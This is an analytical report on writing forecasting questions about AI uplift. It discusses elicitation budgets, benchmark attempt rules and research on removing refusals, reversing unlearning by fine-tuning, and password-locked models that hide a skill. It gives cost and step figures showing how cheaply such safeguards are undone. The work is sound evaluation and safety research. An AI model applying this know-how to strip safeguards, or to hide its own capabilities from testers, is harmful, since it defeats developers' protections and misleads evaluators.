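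The text alone seems to support the organisers' decision in May to annul better than it supports the later Yes. The Yes is a reasonable answer to a slightly different question, whether OpenAI put a model in its High category for biology. Epoch's stated reason goes further, because it concerns whether GPT-5.2 really met the old capability bar. OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking show that it was no longer confident enough to release those models without the safeguards meant for High, but they do not establish that the models met that bar.

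Questions tied to a company's risk ratings will probably tend to resolve YES earlier than questions about demonstrated scores. Tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a cautious developer will raise the rating when scores come near the threshold, before anyone has demonstrated the capability. How much earlier these questions resolve depends on how much risk the developer will accept, so forecasters have to predict that as well as the model's abilities.

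As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High and therefore activated additional safeguards, which made the public product harder to misuse. That decision supports a YES on a question about the model's rating, but a question about the same model's score as deployed could easily have resolved NO.

### One attempt or 128

Elsewhere in the survey the organisers did fix the number of attempts, with different rules for different benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, graded by running hidden tests on the model's code. OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for o3 while the survey was open, but Binksmith and colleagues refused to count it because, by their account, it was the best of five attempts. They accepted only one attempt per problem, reasoning that working software engineers generally cannot check their code against the hidden tests before submitting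 it.

The one-attempt rule may not have helped respondents. Epoch AI lists the benchmark's score at the time of forecasting as 55%, or 71.7% after the o3 announcement, and says some respondents started from 72%. Under the one-attempt rule, the best score had risen only to 62% by the end of December 2024. The median forecast was 88%, and the question resolved at 80.9%. Epoch finds the overshoot slightly puzzling. A starting point that was ten points too high, because it came from a run with more attempts than the rule allowed, could explain part of it.

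The organisers accepted far more than five attempts for RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best score when the survey opened was 0.61, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had 128 separate attempts of up to 30 minutes at each problem, or up to 64 hours in total, and the best attempt counted.

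The limit here was on cost, and an AI result counted if it cost no more than paying people to reach a similar level. Claude's runs cost an estimated $1,300, compared with $1,500 for eight hours of work by the median human expert, who scored 0.66. The cap is inexact because the cost of human work varies with skill and method. Reaching 1.27 by taking the best of eight human attempts cost about $10,000, and the organisers note that a few highly skilled people might reach that score for less.

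It is defensible to accept 128 attempts on a benchmark for speeding up code but refuse five on one for fixing bugs. Researchers who want faster code can time each version and keep the fastest, so scoring the best of many attempts resembles real work. An engineer fixing a bug has no hidden tests to show which attempt is correct. The same reasoning applies to attackers. Someone trying to break into a computer often finds out at once whether an attempt worked, so a best-of-many score is a fair proxy for many cyber questions. Someone with five different answers to a virology problem may need a laboratory and several weeks to find out which is right, so a single attempt, or a rule for choosing without the answer key, seems closer to the attacker's position.

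The RE-Bench question resolved at 1.13, close to the median forecast of 1.1. The match is weaker evidence of good forecasting than it appears, because the organisers had asked for the best score on the original seven tasks and the 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

Leaving out two tasks can change the average substantially. The survey materials gave an estimated ceiling for each task, ranging from 1.25 to 2.53, with an average of 1.82 across all seven. That average falls to 1.54 without the two tasks with the highest ceilings and rises to 2.03 without the two with the lowest. The resolved score could therefore be higher or lower than a full seven-task result, even before accounting for the untested models.

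On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the evaluator changed between the forecast and the resolution. The starting score of 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's internal tests, and the organisers marked it as unconfirmed because they were unsure whether the run had stayed within human cost. The final 40.7% came from Epoch's tests. Epoch's highest figure for o3 was about 18.7%, so the switch to a stricter measurement hid part of the apparent progress during 2025.

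On Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, the median forecast was 62% and the question resolved at 82%. Many of the respondents who explained their reasoning thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because they would attract scrutiny. In the three-factor forecast, this means they put the probability of publication too low. Epoch suspects that the same mistake explains a small part of the low forecast on CBRN. The organisers had specified the 40 original tasks, but the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in a review of her own predictions that Anthropic had reimplemented only 39, of which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32. Including the missing task would have made the score 80% or 82.5%. The difference is too small to matter here, but it could decide a question with a threshold at 81%.

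### Four months of an engineer's time

Jacob Pfau set a more explicit budget in *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, a question on Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly trade with play money. To resolve it positively, an AI system had to beat the combined forecasts of Metaculus users before 2026, with "any amount of scaffolding" allowed. If nobody showed this, and no negative result came out in the last quarter of 2025, the question would resolve to Pfau's own credence, as a percentage, that somebody could do it with "4 months of individual-engineering time". The engineer could fine-tune and scaffold any AI from before 2026, and the result had to beat the community's average Brier score over all yes-or-no questions on Metaculus.

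Some of the terms emerged only in the comments. When a user asked whether the credence covered fine-tuning, Pfau replied that it included limited fine-tuning and that "the berkeley group's level" was fine. He probably meant the researchers behind a 2024 paper on forecasting with language models, which he had linked in the same thread. Citing a published example is a handy way to set an allowance without counting GPU-hours, but readers of the main text would not have found it. Pfau also proposed to require better performance on at least half of Metaculus's questions in a prospective study, one that forecasts events before they happen. When another user asked what that meant, Pfau conceded that his original phrasing had implied all questions.

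The budget is still incomplete. It allows four months of work, but a leading engineer at an AI company would get much more done in that time than a competent hobbyist. Pfau also set no limit on compute or data, and a large cluster of chips would allow much more fine-tuning in four months than a single chip.

Pfau's default rule, the more original part, largely removes the publication factor from the forecast, because he has to estimate what a given effort would achieve whether or not anyone makes that effort. That would be an advantage for uplift questions, whose best evidence often stays private.

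The drawback is that traders end up forecasting Pfau's opinion. He promised not to trade in the market, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but two honest judges could still give estimates of 30% and 80%. A panel would reduce the influence of one person's views, but the underlying estimate would be just as hard to make.

The rule about negative results also has a gap, because the budget applies to Pfau's estimate but not to a failed test that could replace it. If a weakly scaffolded bot lost to the Metaculus community in November 2025, that would be a negative result, and the fallback on Pfau's credence would no longer apply, even though four months of work might have produced a much better bot.

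The likely answer depended on how much scaffolding counted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a Metaculus comparison in which AI was still approaching the community's level in May 2026, but that comparison covers standard models and leaves out scaffolds built for forecasting. A rule that counted only standard models would have pointed towards NO for systems from before 2026. Traders were much less sure under Pfau's rule, with the market at 60% in April 2025 and 51% on 16 December, two weeks before the deadline.

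### Leaving the budget to official statements

Most questions directly about uplift contain no budget at all. Their writers wait for a company or public body to announce that uplift exists. Among the most detailed is Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation*, which concerns people with a high-school education and runs to the end of 2029. It lists five routes to a YES, any one of which is enough:

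- A named body, such as the UK's AI institute, declares that AI has made it materially easier for non-experts to create CBRN threats.
- A peer-reviewed study with government involvement, or an official red-team exercise, demonstrates the uplift for people with a high-school education.
- A peer-reviewed study in a prestigious venue gives extensive evidence of uplift from at least two models, or one in a lesser venue has a high-quality replication.
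- Investigators or courts conclude that AI materially enabled an attempt by someone without higher education in science.
- New AI regulations or export controls cite CBRN risks from non-experts as a justification.

The routes differ greatly in how much elicitation they imply. A government red team might work for months with a version of the model without safeguards, and its success would resolve the question YES even if no member of the public could get the same help. A criminal case would involve whatever help the attacker could get. The regulatory route requires no elicitation, since lawmakers can act against a danger that nobody has demonstrated. A developer's mitigations could block the criminal route without affecting the others. In September 2025 the market stood at 70%, with only six traders.

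Manifold's *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* is based on wording by Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher. It covers any system that can "meaningfully improve the ability of non-expert humans" to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, develop biological or nuclear weapons, or cause other severe harm. A finding about cyberattacks would therefore be enough, although the title mentions only CBRN. A system that works like a slightly better search engine does not count. The market's author would resolve the question using the laboratories' reporting, or independent reports if the laboratories seemed untrustworthy.

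In June 2025 traders put the probability that such a system would exist by 1 January 2026 at 57%. The next month OpenAI announced that it would treat ChatGPT agent as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. A judge who relies on company reporting has to decide how to interpret that announcement, as the survey's organisers did. But the word "exists" implies that an unreleased or unprotected version counts, so safeguards on the public product should not make the question resolve NO.

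A trader anticipated this problem on Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, which runs to the end of 2026. He expected companies to make vague statements about a "concerning and extensive capacity" to help, and asked how the author would resolve the question if they did. The author replied that such a statement would be too vague, but that he would lean towards YES if a laboratory announced that rigorous experiments had shown expert-level knowledge of bioterrorism. He considered that roughly equivalent to OpenAI's High rating or to ASL-3, a safety level in Anthropic's policy. That equivalence no longer held after OpenAI's precautionary decision, because OpenAI adopted the High rating without claiming such proof.

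Deferring to a single company can also leave forecasters with very little evidence. Metaculus' *When will Google first report* (2025) concerns the date on which Google announces that one of its models has met CBRN uplift level 1, a threshold in the company's safety policy. Google chooses the elicitation, interprets the results and decides whether to report them. By November 2025 the question had one forecaster, whose estimate was later than June 2036, after the question's closing date.

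Official statements from companies and government institutes can draw on tests of model versions that outsiders never see, and a bare conclusion helps attackers less than a published score with its method. A question about what institutions will say needs no elicitation budget. But a reader who wants to know what attackers could get from a model learns much less, because the statement may not reveal how hard the testers tried.

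### Elicitation terms in predictions for 2026

Some predictions for 2026 state their elicitation terms more explicitly, though mostly outside biology and cybersecurity. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, predicts that by the end of the year AI will play a video game such as Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The model must have "no special fine-tuning and only a generic scaffold", with no more hand-holding than the existing project Claude Plays Pokémon provides. These terms limit both fine-tuning and scaffolding, and judges can compare a new scaffold with the named project's.

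Cotra concedes that a precise prediction would also need to limit the compute a model may use during the attempt. She doubts the exact limit usually matters, because a model either fails at any realistic budget or succeeds far more cheaply than a person. Where it does matter, she would set the budget at about what a human would charge for the task. If the test is too expensive to run, she will rely on the judgement of friends who understand current AI well, which is similar to Pfau's fallback.

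Her argument is plausible for games and party planning but weaker for uplift. Developers of video-game scaffolds aren't trying to stop the model from playing, whereas safeguards against uplift are meant to create cases in between, where the model has the capability but eliciting it takes a lot of work.

*AI and Its Consequences* includes a question on whether an AI will reliably detect violations of chess's touch-move rule on video by the end of 2026. It resolves YES only if red teamers or the public have had "ample opportunity" to find games that the system misjudges. A claim that safeguards work needs a similar requirement for the effort spent looking for failures. The question doesn't define "ample", so the judges have to decide how many hours are enough.

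Other question writers let a named evaluator set the elicitation budget. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* takes its scores from a specific FrontierMath leaderboard, the Epoch Capabilities Index and a METR page on the length of tasks AI systems can complete. As with SecureBio's dashboard, this means every model is tested in roughly the same way, as long as the evaluator doesn't change its methods. The AI Digest survey also has a 2026 edition, and Lifland lists uplift among its topics.

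The table sets out the main cases. "Starting model" means the version from which elicitation begins.

| Question | Starting model | Budget stated | Who judges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reports High on CBRN | OpenAI model, pre-mitigation | None beyond the version | Survey organisers; Metaculus for its copy | Organisers planned to annul, then Yes; Metaculus copy unresolved in July 2026 |
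| OpenAI reports High on persuasion | OpenAI model, pre-mitigation | None beyond the version | Survey organisers; Metaculus for its copy | Annulled in the survey; Metaculus copy unresolved in July 2026 |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score | Any | One attempt per problem | Survey organisers | 80.9% |
| Best RE-Bench score | Any | No more than human cost; many attempts allowed | Survey organisers | 1.13, from five of seven tasks |
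| AI beats the Metaculus community | Any AI from before 2026 | Any scaffolding; limited fine-tuning and four months of one engineer's time for the fallback | Pfau | 51% on 16 December 2025 |
| CBRN uplift by 2030 | Unspecified | None | Question's author, from official statements, studies or court records | 70% in September 2025 |
| Carlini's wording on severe harm | Any system that exists | None | Question's author, from company or independent reports | 57% for January 2026, as of June 2025 |
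| Google reports CBRN uplift level 1 | Unspecified | None | Google's report decides | One forecaster by November 2025 |
| AI plays Pokémon like a ten-year-old | Any, without special fine-tuning | Generic scaffold; compute at about human cost | Cotra, with advice from friends | Due at the end of 2026 |

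## Experiments on fine-tuning steps, compute and data

Hardly any of these questions specify an amount of fine-tuning, although fine-tuning tests a weight-level mitigation more directly than any other allowance. Controlled experiments provide some figures. Researchers suppress a capability in a model whose original score they know, train the model further, and record how much of the score returns. They usually measure the training in steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and the training software adjusts its parameters once. In some experiments the suppressed knowledge largely returned after one step, while other models have resisted 10,000 steps.

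### Skills hidden behind a password

If a model fails a test, the tester usually can't tell whether it lacks the skill or just isn't showing it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by building models that certainly had the skill. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

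The locked models needed very little training to recover most of their hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, one good worked answer was often enough. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries less information than a full solution. When the worked answers came from a weaker model, the locked models fell short of their full performance, however many answers the researchers used.

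Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for correct answers instead of showing it any. In one version, the model made 32,000 attempts over 50 rounds and trained on the best tenth. This recovered most of the coding skill but worked poorly in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model too weak to find correct solutions by chance. An allowance for this kind of training probably adds less in biology than in cybersecurity, because answers about virology are much harder to check than code.

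The researchers acknowledge that a password is a simple switch, and that a real model's hidden abilities could depend on context in more complicated ways. They also did not try to build a lock that resists fine-tuning. In very small models (18 million parameters) that had the lock from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. The result applies best to refusal training, which also leaves the skill in place.

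In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found refusals similarly easy to remove from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model with roughly 120 billion parameters. Before OpenAI published the model's weights, they gave it extra training that rewarded compliance. This cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero and preserved its general abilities. The released model scores zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refuses to answer. After further training in biology, the model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

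### Unlearning and 16 steps of training

Unlearning, unlike refusal training, is meant to remove the knowledge itself. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model, using the biology questions in WMDP. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. The original model scored 70%, and the unlearned versions scored between 24% and 32%. Those scores alone would suggest that the knowledge was gone.

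Che and colleagues fine-tuned the eight models on no more than 128 examples, taken from biology papers or, in some runs, from ordinary Wikipedia articles. Most of the lost capability came back within 16 steps. With a batch of 64 examples, a single step raised the scores of six models by more than 25 percentage points. The researchers also tried other ways of tampering with the models, but fine-tuning was especially effective. The best attack on each model returned seven of the eight scores to between 57% and 71%. The exception was the model trained with TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, whose score rose only from 28% to 36%. But that model struggled with basic fluency, so its resistance is weak evidence that the method succeeded.

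Attacks that changed only the prompt did much worse, and the best of five reached between 27% and 39%, depending on the model. With a threshold of 50%, a question that allowed only prompt attacks would resolve NO for all eight models. If it also allowed tampering with the weights, including 16 steps of fine-tuning, it would resolve YES for seven of them. Unlearning had only slightly increased the amount of elicitation needed to cross the threshold.

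Newer methods have the same weakness. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 fine-tuning steps with eight examples each restored nearly all of the WMDP biology score, even for the method the paper proposes. For the older methods, training on Wikipedia text was enough. A developer that keeps the weights and lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers can defend against this by applying the unlearning again afterwards. In the paper's tests, this lowered the biology score even in models trained directly on the forgotten material.

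The same unlearning could therefore remain effective when users can fine-tune the model only through an interface, but fail once the weights are public. A clause that allows fine-tuning through an interface has to specify whether the developer may alter the fine-tuned model before the test.

Researchers have made some progress on unlearning that withstands fine-tuning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a reinforced version of a standard unlearning method on Zephyr-7B-beta. With the standard method, fine-tuning on 60 samples of the forgotten material raised accuracy on WMDP biology from 26% to 63%. With the reinforced version, accuracy was 36% after the same number of samples. That is a large improvement, but 60 samples is a very small fine-tuning budget.

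### Filtering the training data

A model can't recover what it never learnt, which is the main argument for filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the data. For the others, they first removed documents about biological topics with potential for misuse, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on WMDP biology, compared with 39.9% for a model trained with a strict filter and 41.2% for one with a slightly looser filter.

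Those scores overstate what the filtered models knew. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test. They therefore removed the questions that three other models had answered correctly when shown only the options. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, while the filtered ones scored 34.7% and 33.9%. A forecasting question with a 45% threshold on the full test could resolve YES for a model that preferred long answers, even if it knew no virology.

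The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on scientific papers about the filtered topics. The amount of text is 300 million tokens in the summary and 305 million in the methods section. Both figures are consistent with the set-up, since each step used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or at most 328 million tokens in total. They report that, over this range, filtering was more than ten times as resistant as the best safeguards added after training. They plot the scores during fine-tuning as curves averaged over four runs, which are fine for comparing methods but make it hard for a resolver to tell whether a model passed 45%.

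Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the removed topics. This difference from unlearning is important because attackers can get unrelated text for free.

O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 10,000 steps. They write that different attacks would probably bring out more, so someone with a better method might need fewer steps. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a reply to their work, also challenges their explanation. Its experiments rewrote part of the unfiltered model's parameters in an equivalent form that left its outputs unchanged. The unfiltered model then recovered more slowly than the filtered one, although it had lost no knowledge.

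The reply limits this conclusion to its own runs and budget. Still, slow recovery alone does not prove that knowledge is absent.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. They measured how much fine-tuning a model needed to match one trained on unfiltered data. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as an unlearned model, and a model trained with only individual tokens removed needed 13 times as many.

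The choice of target score may explain part of the difference from the earlier result. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the unlearned model, its errors fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. A threshold halfway to the original score would probably favour filtering more than one that required full recovery. Question writers therefore have reason to be wary of a claim that a mitigation is "ten times harder to undo" if it doesn't give a target score.

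### Filtered models of genes and proteins

Filtering has done worse in models trained on biological sequences instead of human language. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a genome model. Its developers had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned it on public virus sequences, holding some back for testing. Within 50 steps, or 0.72 hours on one H100 chip, it predicted sequences from an unseen species in the same genus as the fine-tuning data about as well as harmless sequences of a kind it had trained on.

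Fine-tuning worked much less well when the training data excluded a whole genus. In one virus family, 1,000 steps reduced the measure of prediction error by about 20%, but in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. A question with a budget of 2,000 steps could therefore resolve either way, depending on how closely the test data resembles the training data.

In a different test, the model predicted the effects of mutations. The average correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 fine-tuning steps, which took 28.9 GPU-hours. Wei and colleagues reached 0.159 on a slightly different set of mutations without fine-tuning, by fitting a simple predictor to the model's internal signals. The model evidently contained some relevant information despite the filter. They stress that correlations this low are not readily useful to an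 attacker.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters that were trained without viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing protein families restored almost all the lost performance. Larger models needed more compute to recover, so filtering caused some delay that increased with model size.

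### A large budget that ended in NO

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Besides removing refusals from gpt-oss-120b, they trained the model to use a web browser on biology problems, with rewards for good answers. In their own biology tests, the trained model beat OpenAI's earlier model o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average.

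In cybersecurity, training on 264 hacking exercises slightly improved the score on professional-level problems, but the difference was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

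This is fairly strong evidence for a NO, because few outside attackers could match the effort. But it comes from the developer, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that it includes no figures for examples, batch size or steps. The seven-figure sum describes the imagined attacker, so a question writer can't use it to work out what OpenAI spent.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. They say that restoring the filtered documents might bring further gains. A clause with a large data allowance would include that experiment.

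### From steps to GPU-hours and dollars

A limit of "up to 1,000 steps" leaves most of the work undefined, because the amount of work in each step can vary. In O'Brien and colleagues' comparison of earlier tests, Łucki and colleagues ran up to 3,000 steps with one example per step, while Tamirisa and colleagues ran up to 500 steps with up to 128 examples per step. At those batch sizes, 3,000 steps cover 3,000 examples and 500 steps cover 64,000. Longer examples also add to the work in each step.

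The number of steps needed for recovery also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports tests of several unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some methods made recovery take more steps, but only at small learning rates. At the smallest rates, recovery was still incomplete after 510 steps.

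Some training settings recover nothing from any model. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats one relearning test with different settings and finds that one common training algorithm left every score unchanged, while another ruined the models' general abilities. The paper treats such settings as uninformative about robustness, and resolvers should too. Otherwise a tester could use up the whole allowance on a setting that never works and report a NO.

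*DETER* (2026), which suppresses a subject during pretraining, follows Rathi and Radford in tuning the learning rate before measuring how much fine-tuning the model needs to relearn the subject. A clause could require that tuning, and also a check that the same procedure restores the knowledge in a model that has undergone ordinary unlearning.

A fixed procedure is still useful for ranking methods. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) allows every model 50 documents, five passes through them and at most 500 steps. Its results are meant only to show which models are more robust at that setting, since a stronger attack would recover more from all of them. A fixed procedure is less suitable for forecasting questions with a threshold, because they need the absolute score.

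Compute is a better unit because it combines model size with the amount of text. A common approximation for training is

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens.

FLOP here means floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications. The model needs about two of them per parameter to process each token, and the training software needs about four more to work out the adjustment. For the longest runs in *Deep Ignorance*, this gives

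6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would finish one run in about 31,000 seconds, or 8.6 hours. That speed is a reasonable assumption, since O'Brien and colleagues reached about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ per GPU when they first trained the models. They write that the attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* takes this as the total for all four runs, which gives 8.5 GPU-hours per run, close to the estimate above. If each run had taken 17 hours on both chips, the figure would be 34 GPU-hours per run.

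Renting one GPU for 8.6 hours would cost about $26 at an assumed $3 an hour, or $86 at $10 an hour. Both are less than 1% of $10,000, the bottom of Righetti's range for small groups of non-experts. The 16-step attacks on unlearning cost almost nothing, since they would take about four minutes on the same GPU even with 64 examples of 2,048 tokens in every step.

Fine-tuning larger models takes more compute. The same 300 million tokens would take about 88 GPU-hours on a model with 70 billion parameters, and ten times that on one with 700 billion. A limit of ten GPU-hours would allow the whole *Deep Ignorance* procedure on the small model but only about a ninth of it on the 70-billion-parameter one. This difference is appropriate if the limit represents an attacker's resources, since attackers also need more compute to train larger models. A limit in tokens would be better for a question that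 compares mitigations across models.

The number of steps can also be a misleading measure of compute. Fine-tuning Evo 2 for 2,000 steps took 28.9 GPU-hours, or 52 GPU-seconds per step. *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned a model of almost the same size for 10,000 steps in 8.5 GPU-hours, or about three GPU-seconds per step. The Evo 2 run therefore used more than three times as much GPU time for a fifth as many steps.

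### Four kinds of training data

If computing is this cheap, data may be the more important limit, as O'Brien and colleagues also argue. Anyone who can run 100 steps can easily run several thousand more, but good data on a dangerous subject is harder to get. A clause needs to treat four kinds of data separately.

- Unrelated text, such as Wikipedia articles, is free. It was enough to undo many unlearning methods, but it did not restore knowledge that filtering had kept out.
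- Published literature on the subject is mostly within reach of a patient attacker. Fine-tuning on biology papers undid unlearning within 16 steps in the work of Che and colleagues, and *Deep Ignorance* used 24,453 documents of this kind. Somebody still has to find and sort them.
- Expert-made data costs far more. The makers of WMDP reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help for good training material, though they don't know how the effort put into a dataset relates to its effect.
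- Items that resemble the test can raise a score without making the model more useful to an attacker. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, the models trained on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and faced 255 others from the same benchmark.

*Deep Ignorance* gives a rough idea of how much practice with the multiple-choice format raises scores. The researchers trained two models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing those that might teach the biology filtered out of one model's training data. The unfiltered model gained 2.1 points on the harder WMDP biology questions and the filtered one gained 2.0. This is small compared with the gap between the models, but it would matter to a forecasting question whose threshold was within about two points of the score. Training on questions from WMDP itself could add more, because the model might learn shortcuts such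 as guessing the longest answer.

Wallace and colleagues mixed several of these kinds of data, including public biology question sets such as WMDP, company datasets, and faulty laboratory protocols written by o3. They note that assembling some of this data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The method suits a worst-case estimate, but a clause about an attacker with basic skills should probably exclude expert-made data, or require the tester to report the score with and without it.

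A prompt can also give a model information without any training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer given the right paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstracts. Circuit-Breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal processing of forbidden topics, resisted these prompts. None of the defences withstood the prompts combined with fine-tuning.

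They add that an attacker with the right document may not need the model much, since a person could read it too. A test with documents therefore measures reading and reasoning more than stored knowledge. If the clause allows documents, filtering will probably make little difference to the answer.

### Restoring knowledge or teaching it

These experiments mix two effects of fine-tuning, which can recover a capability still in the model's parameters or teach the model a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompts. Asking a model to translate like a professional elicits French it has already learned, while pasting in a French dictionary supplies the French. They write that with fine-tuning, it is not always clear whether a capability was hidden or has been reintroduced.

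Comparison with an untouched model can help show whether fine-tuning restored suppressed knowledge or taught something new. In the tests by Che and colleagues, the best tampering attack raised the original Llama model only from 70% to 71%, while the same kinds of attack raised most of the unlearned versions by more than 30 points. If the training had mainly taught new biology, the original should have gained more than one point, unless it already knew nearly everything in the papers. Recovery after training on Wikipedia text also suggests that the knowledge was already there, since general articles are unlikely to teach much specialised virology. The filtered models gained nothing from such text, so their later progress on scientific papers looks more like learning.

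A clause has to specify whether knowledge added by fine-tuning counts, because otherwise the same run can support either answer. Suppose a model trained on filtered data passes the threshold after nine GPU-hours of fine-tuning on published papers. The question resolves YES if the clause counts any score achieved within the budget. It should resolve NO if the clause counts only knowledge already in the released weights, because the tester added knowledge that the developer had filtered out.

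For most uplift questions, it seems better to count both what the model already knew and what it learnt in fine-tuning. An attacker gets the same help either way, and testers can't always separate the two. The drawback is that many models would pass with enough data and compute, so a YES may depend more on the training data than on the model. One remedy is to require the model to do better than an older open model given the same elicitation budget. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models for a similar reason, but they did not fine-tune the others, so they underestimated what those models could do.

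A question about whether a developer really removed some knowledge needs the narrower rule. The clause could limit fine-tuning to unrelated text, which already reveals much of what ordinary unlearning hides. This test would miss some hidden knowledge, so the rule is a little less accurate, but it avoids counting what the model learns during fine-tuning as knowledge it already had.

Shah and colleagues' gold standard, under which restoring a capability takes as many resources as creating it, also looks less reassuring after these experiments. A perfectly filtered model meets it by definition. Yet the whole fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. A model that already handles scientific English needs little training to learn one more subject, so even a perfect filter may add only days of computing on a model of this size.

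### Which mitigations survive which budgets

The table gives the main results for weight-level mitigations. Percentages are scores on WMDP biology.

| Mitigation and model | Fine-tuning | Score before fine-tuning | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight unlearning methods, 8 billion parameters (Che and colleagues) | Up to 16 steps and 128 examples; biology papers or Wikipedia text | 24–32% (70% originally) | 57–71% for seven; 36% for TAR, with poor fluency (best tampering attack) |
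| Standard unlearning, 7 billion (*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*) | 60 samples of the forgotten material | 26% | 63% |
| Reinforced unlearning, same model | 60 samples of the forgotten material | Not comparable | 36% |
| Filtered text, 6.9 billion (O'Brien and colleagues) | Same procedure as below, but on Wikipedia text | 40–41% (53% unfiltered) | No improvement |
| Filtered text, same models | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens; scientific papers | 40–41% | Curves only; over ten times as resistant as safeguards added after training |
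| Filtered genomes, 7 billion (Wei and colleagues) | 2,000 steps, 28.9 GPU-hours; virus sequences | Correlation of 0.034 | Correlation of 0.164 |

Ordinary unlearning can keep an answer at NO if testers may use only prompts, or if they fine-tune through an interface and the developer then reapplies the unlearning. It isn't reliable once testers have the weights and a budget of 16 to 200 fine-tuning steps. Reinforced unlearning has withstood fine-tuning on 60 samples, but that is too few to support a NO under a realistic budget for someone with the weights.

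Strict text filtering holds up against fine-tuning on any amount of unrelated text that researchers have tried. When testers fine-tune on published papers, it has a good chance of holding up for up to about nine GPU-hours on a model with 7 billion parameters, as long as the threshold lies between the filtered and unfiltered scores. It fails if the clause lets testers put the relevant documents in the prompt. In genome models, filtering failed in under one GPU-hour when the test species had close relatives in the training data, but it held for 2,000 steps in one family when a whole genus was missing.

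## Experiments on inference compute, scaffolding and repeated attempts

A tester can raise a model's score substantially without changing its weights by letting it work longer on each task, running it inside better software, or giving it more attempts. A clause that limits only fine-tuning allows all three methods.

### Longer runs on the same tasks

Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the processing a trained model uses while it works on a task. Testers usually count it in tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been estimating progress in cyber capability from runs capped at 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, varied the cap and recorded how scores changed. It used seven benchmarks, by The Decoder's count, covering cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare.

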